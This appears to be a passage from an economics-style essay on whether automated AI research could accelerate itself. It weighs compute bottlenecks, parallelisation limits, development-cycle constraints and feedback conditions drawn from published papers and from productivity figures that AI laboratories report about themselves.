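| Estimate of σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Standard error, clustered by firm | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Monte Carlo standard error | 0.66 | 0.42 |

A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The same history can produce both results. Suppose a laboratory's headcount grows 2.5-fold, its research computing and its largest training run both grow 1,000-fold, and computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. Computing per researcher rises 400-fold in response to a tenfold drop in its relative price, which implies a σ of 2.6. But a frontier experiment now takes 1,000 times as much computing, so it costs 100 times as much relative to wages. The number of such experiments per researcher falls by 60 percent, which implies a σ of only 0.2.

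Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant at every laboratory, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio was constant over the years, but nobody has shown that it was. The first estimate uses raw computing power, but if that were the right measure, taking the size of training runs into account should not have changed the result.

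Forecasters have had to assume how far computing power limits research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat computing power for experiments as the only input to research, which rules out a software-only explosion by assumption. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, at one.

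### If better algorithms make experiments cheaper

Davidson also argues that research needs experiments, and that better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. A CES function describes how inputs combine at a given moment, so it does not include this effect by itself. An alternative model holds the hardware constant and lets each discovery make both the chips and the researchers more productive.

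Suppose the number of useful experiments is proportional to A^κ. If κ is one, doubling the quality of algorithms doubles the number of experiments, and if κ is zero, it adds none. Even if experiments and labour are needed in fixed proportions, research effort can then grow as fast as the number of experiments. For κ between zero and one, progress accelerates if

φ + κλ > 1

With φ at 0.4 and λ at 0.8, an explosion requires κ to be above 0.75. Complementary inputs therefore don't rule out an explosion, provided progress in algorithms relieves the shortage of experiments quickly enough.

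The value of κ depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. If researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, better algorithms may not help, because they make the experiments and the training runs more efficient by the same factor. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has kept falling over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against fixed proportions between researchers and near-frontier experiments, but weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because the number of researchers was growing quickly and could have made up for the decline in experiments.

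Small experiments also seem to miss much of the benefit that new algorithms bring at large scale. One analysis cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found that algorithmic progress had raised training efficiency 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If that pattern continues, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips might discover excellent algorithms that it has too little computing power to use. But laboratories may have found algorithms suited to large models because they expected to build large models. With a fixed number of chips, they would have reason to look for algorithms that work well at a smaller scale.

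### More copies, same calendar

A laboratory with enough chips can run thousands of copies of an AI researcher, but the copies may duplicate each other's work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) compares research with manufacturing. Adding an identical factory doubles output, but an identical research team may write the same paper as the first, and the duplicate is almost worthless.

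The exponent λ is one way to represent this waste. If λ is 0.5 and experiments are not a bottleneck, 100 times as many researchers make progress only 10 times as fast. Under this formula, enough researchers could still produce any speed, but Amdahl's law limits the speed if some of the work has to happen in sequence.

| Copies | Speed-up with λ = 0.5 | Speed-up if 5% of the work is sequential |
|---|---|---|
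| 100 | 10 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 20 |

With a hundred copies, the law with the ceiling gives the higher speed. A laboratory's early experience could therefore be a poor guide to what a million copies would achieve.

Faster thinking avoids some of this waste. With λ at 0.5, a thousand copies working at human speed make progress about 32 times as fast as one such copy. A hundred copies that think ten times as fast provide the same labour but make progress 100 times as fast as the single human-speed copy, as long as their experiments speed up too.

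Experiments may not speed up, because one often depends on the result of another, and training a new model can take months. Suppose a new model takes twelve months, eight for work that copies can share and four for the final training run. Unlimited copies cut the total to four months, a threefold speed-up. Forethought answers that more efficient algorithms can shorten training runs as well. If they halve the final run, the speed-up is sixfold. But a laboratory might prefer to train a better model for the full four months, as Gustafson's users chose to solve larger problems rather than get results sooner.

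Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates how much the development cycle matters. Suppose each gain in AI's research ability leads to a gain R times as large in the next generation, which arrives after τ years. However fast the research itself goes, gains then cannot grow faster than

ln(R)/τ

per year. If R is 2 and a generation takes six months, gains can grow at most fourfold a year. A three-month cycle would raise that to sixteenfold. Burtsev also expects R to fall as a given approach to AI runs out of good ideas, so a period of acceleration may end by itself. His scenarios are illustrations, since nobody has measured R.

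One small test suggests that extra AI labour can quickly hit diminishing returns. METR researchers had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress more or less stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Spending on human labour kept producing improvements for longer. The result comes from a single run on one task, so it is weak evidence of what a large team of agents could do.

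### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, including Whitfill, Wu and Trammell, avoids having to know σ. It asks how much a small improvement in AI now speeds up the next one. Progress in algorithms sustains its own acceleration if

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1

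The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, so the return is one. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points on this index, which makes the last term about 6.5.

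They know least about the middle term, so they calculate how large it would have to be. Each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 percent more productive.

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration. That would have required a roughly tenfold gain in research productivity over the same 16 points.

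This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, and another that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. Putting these into the condition gives:

| | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold gain applies to all research effort | 0.56 | 1.2 |
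| Fourfold gain applies only to labour, a third of the effort | 0.19 | 0.39 |

One of the four combinations gives a value above 1. It is probably the least realistic, because in it a gain in labour counts as a gain in everything, and Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold gain is very likely too high. Still, in the upper row, a different estimate of algorithmic progress is enough to reverse the published result.

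An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If research had become only 1.3 times as productive after the first 12 points and four times as productive after all 16, each of the last four points would have added 32 percent, twice the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been increasing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a later note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration very loose and a first draft.

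Even if AI research began to accelerate, the acceleration might last only until another part of AI development became the bottleneck. By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only one of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power for training, overall efficiency can at most double. AI may also improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster, and more slowly at judging which research direction is promising.

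### What the laboratories report

The most recent figures on AI's contribution to research come from the laboratories themselves. Cunningham and colleagues collect several:

| Company | Self-reported measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff's own estimate of their productivity gain from Claude, 2026 | About 4 times |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day, from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | About 8 times as many lines |
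| Anthropic | How often Claude made better research decisions than people | 50% for 2025 models, 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing used to run AI for internal coding, over six months to July 2026 | 100 times as large |

None of these figures measures how much faster algorithms are improving. Lines of code are an especially poor guide, since review or experiments may be the slow step. OpenAI's hundredfold increase shows that the company finds AI coding worth much more of its computing power than before, but it also means that the share was at most 1 percent six months earlier. The gains in a METR survey of technical workers, also self-reported, were smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times.

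Better evidence would have to come from inside the laboratories. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) proposes giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper alternative of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If managers expected little from doubling either one alone but a great deal from doubling both, that would suggest that researchers and computing power are strong complements.
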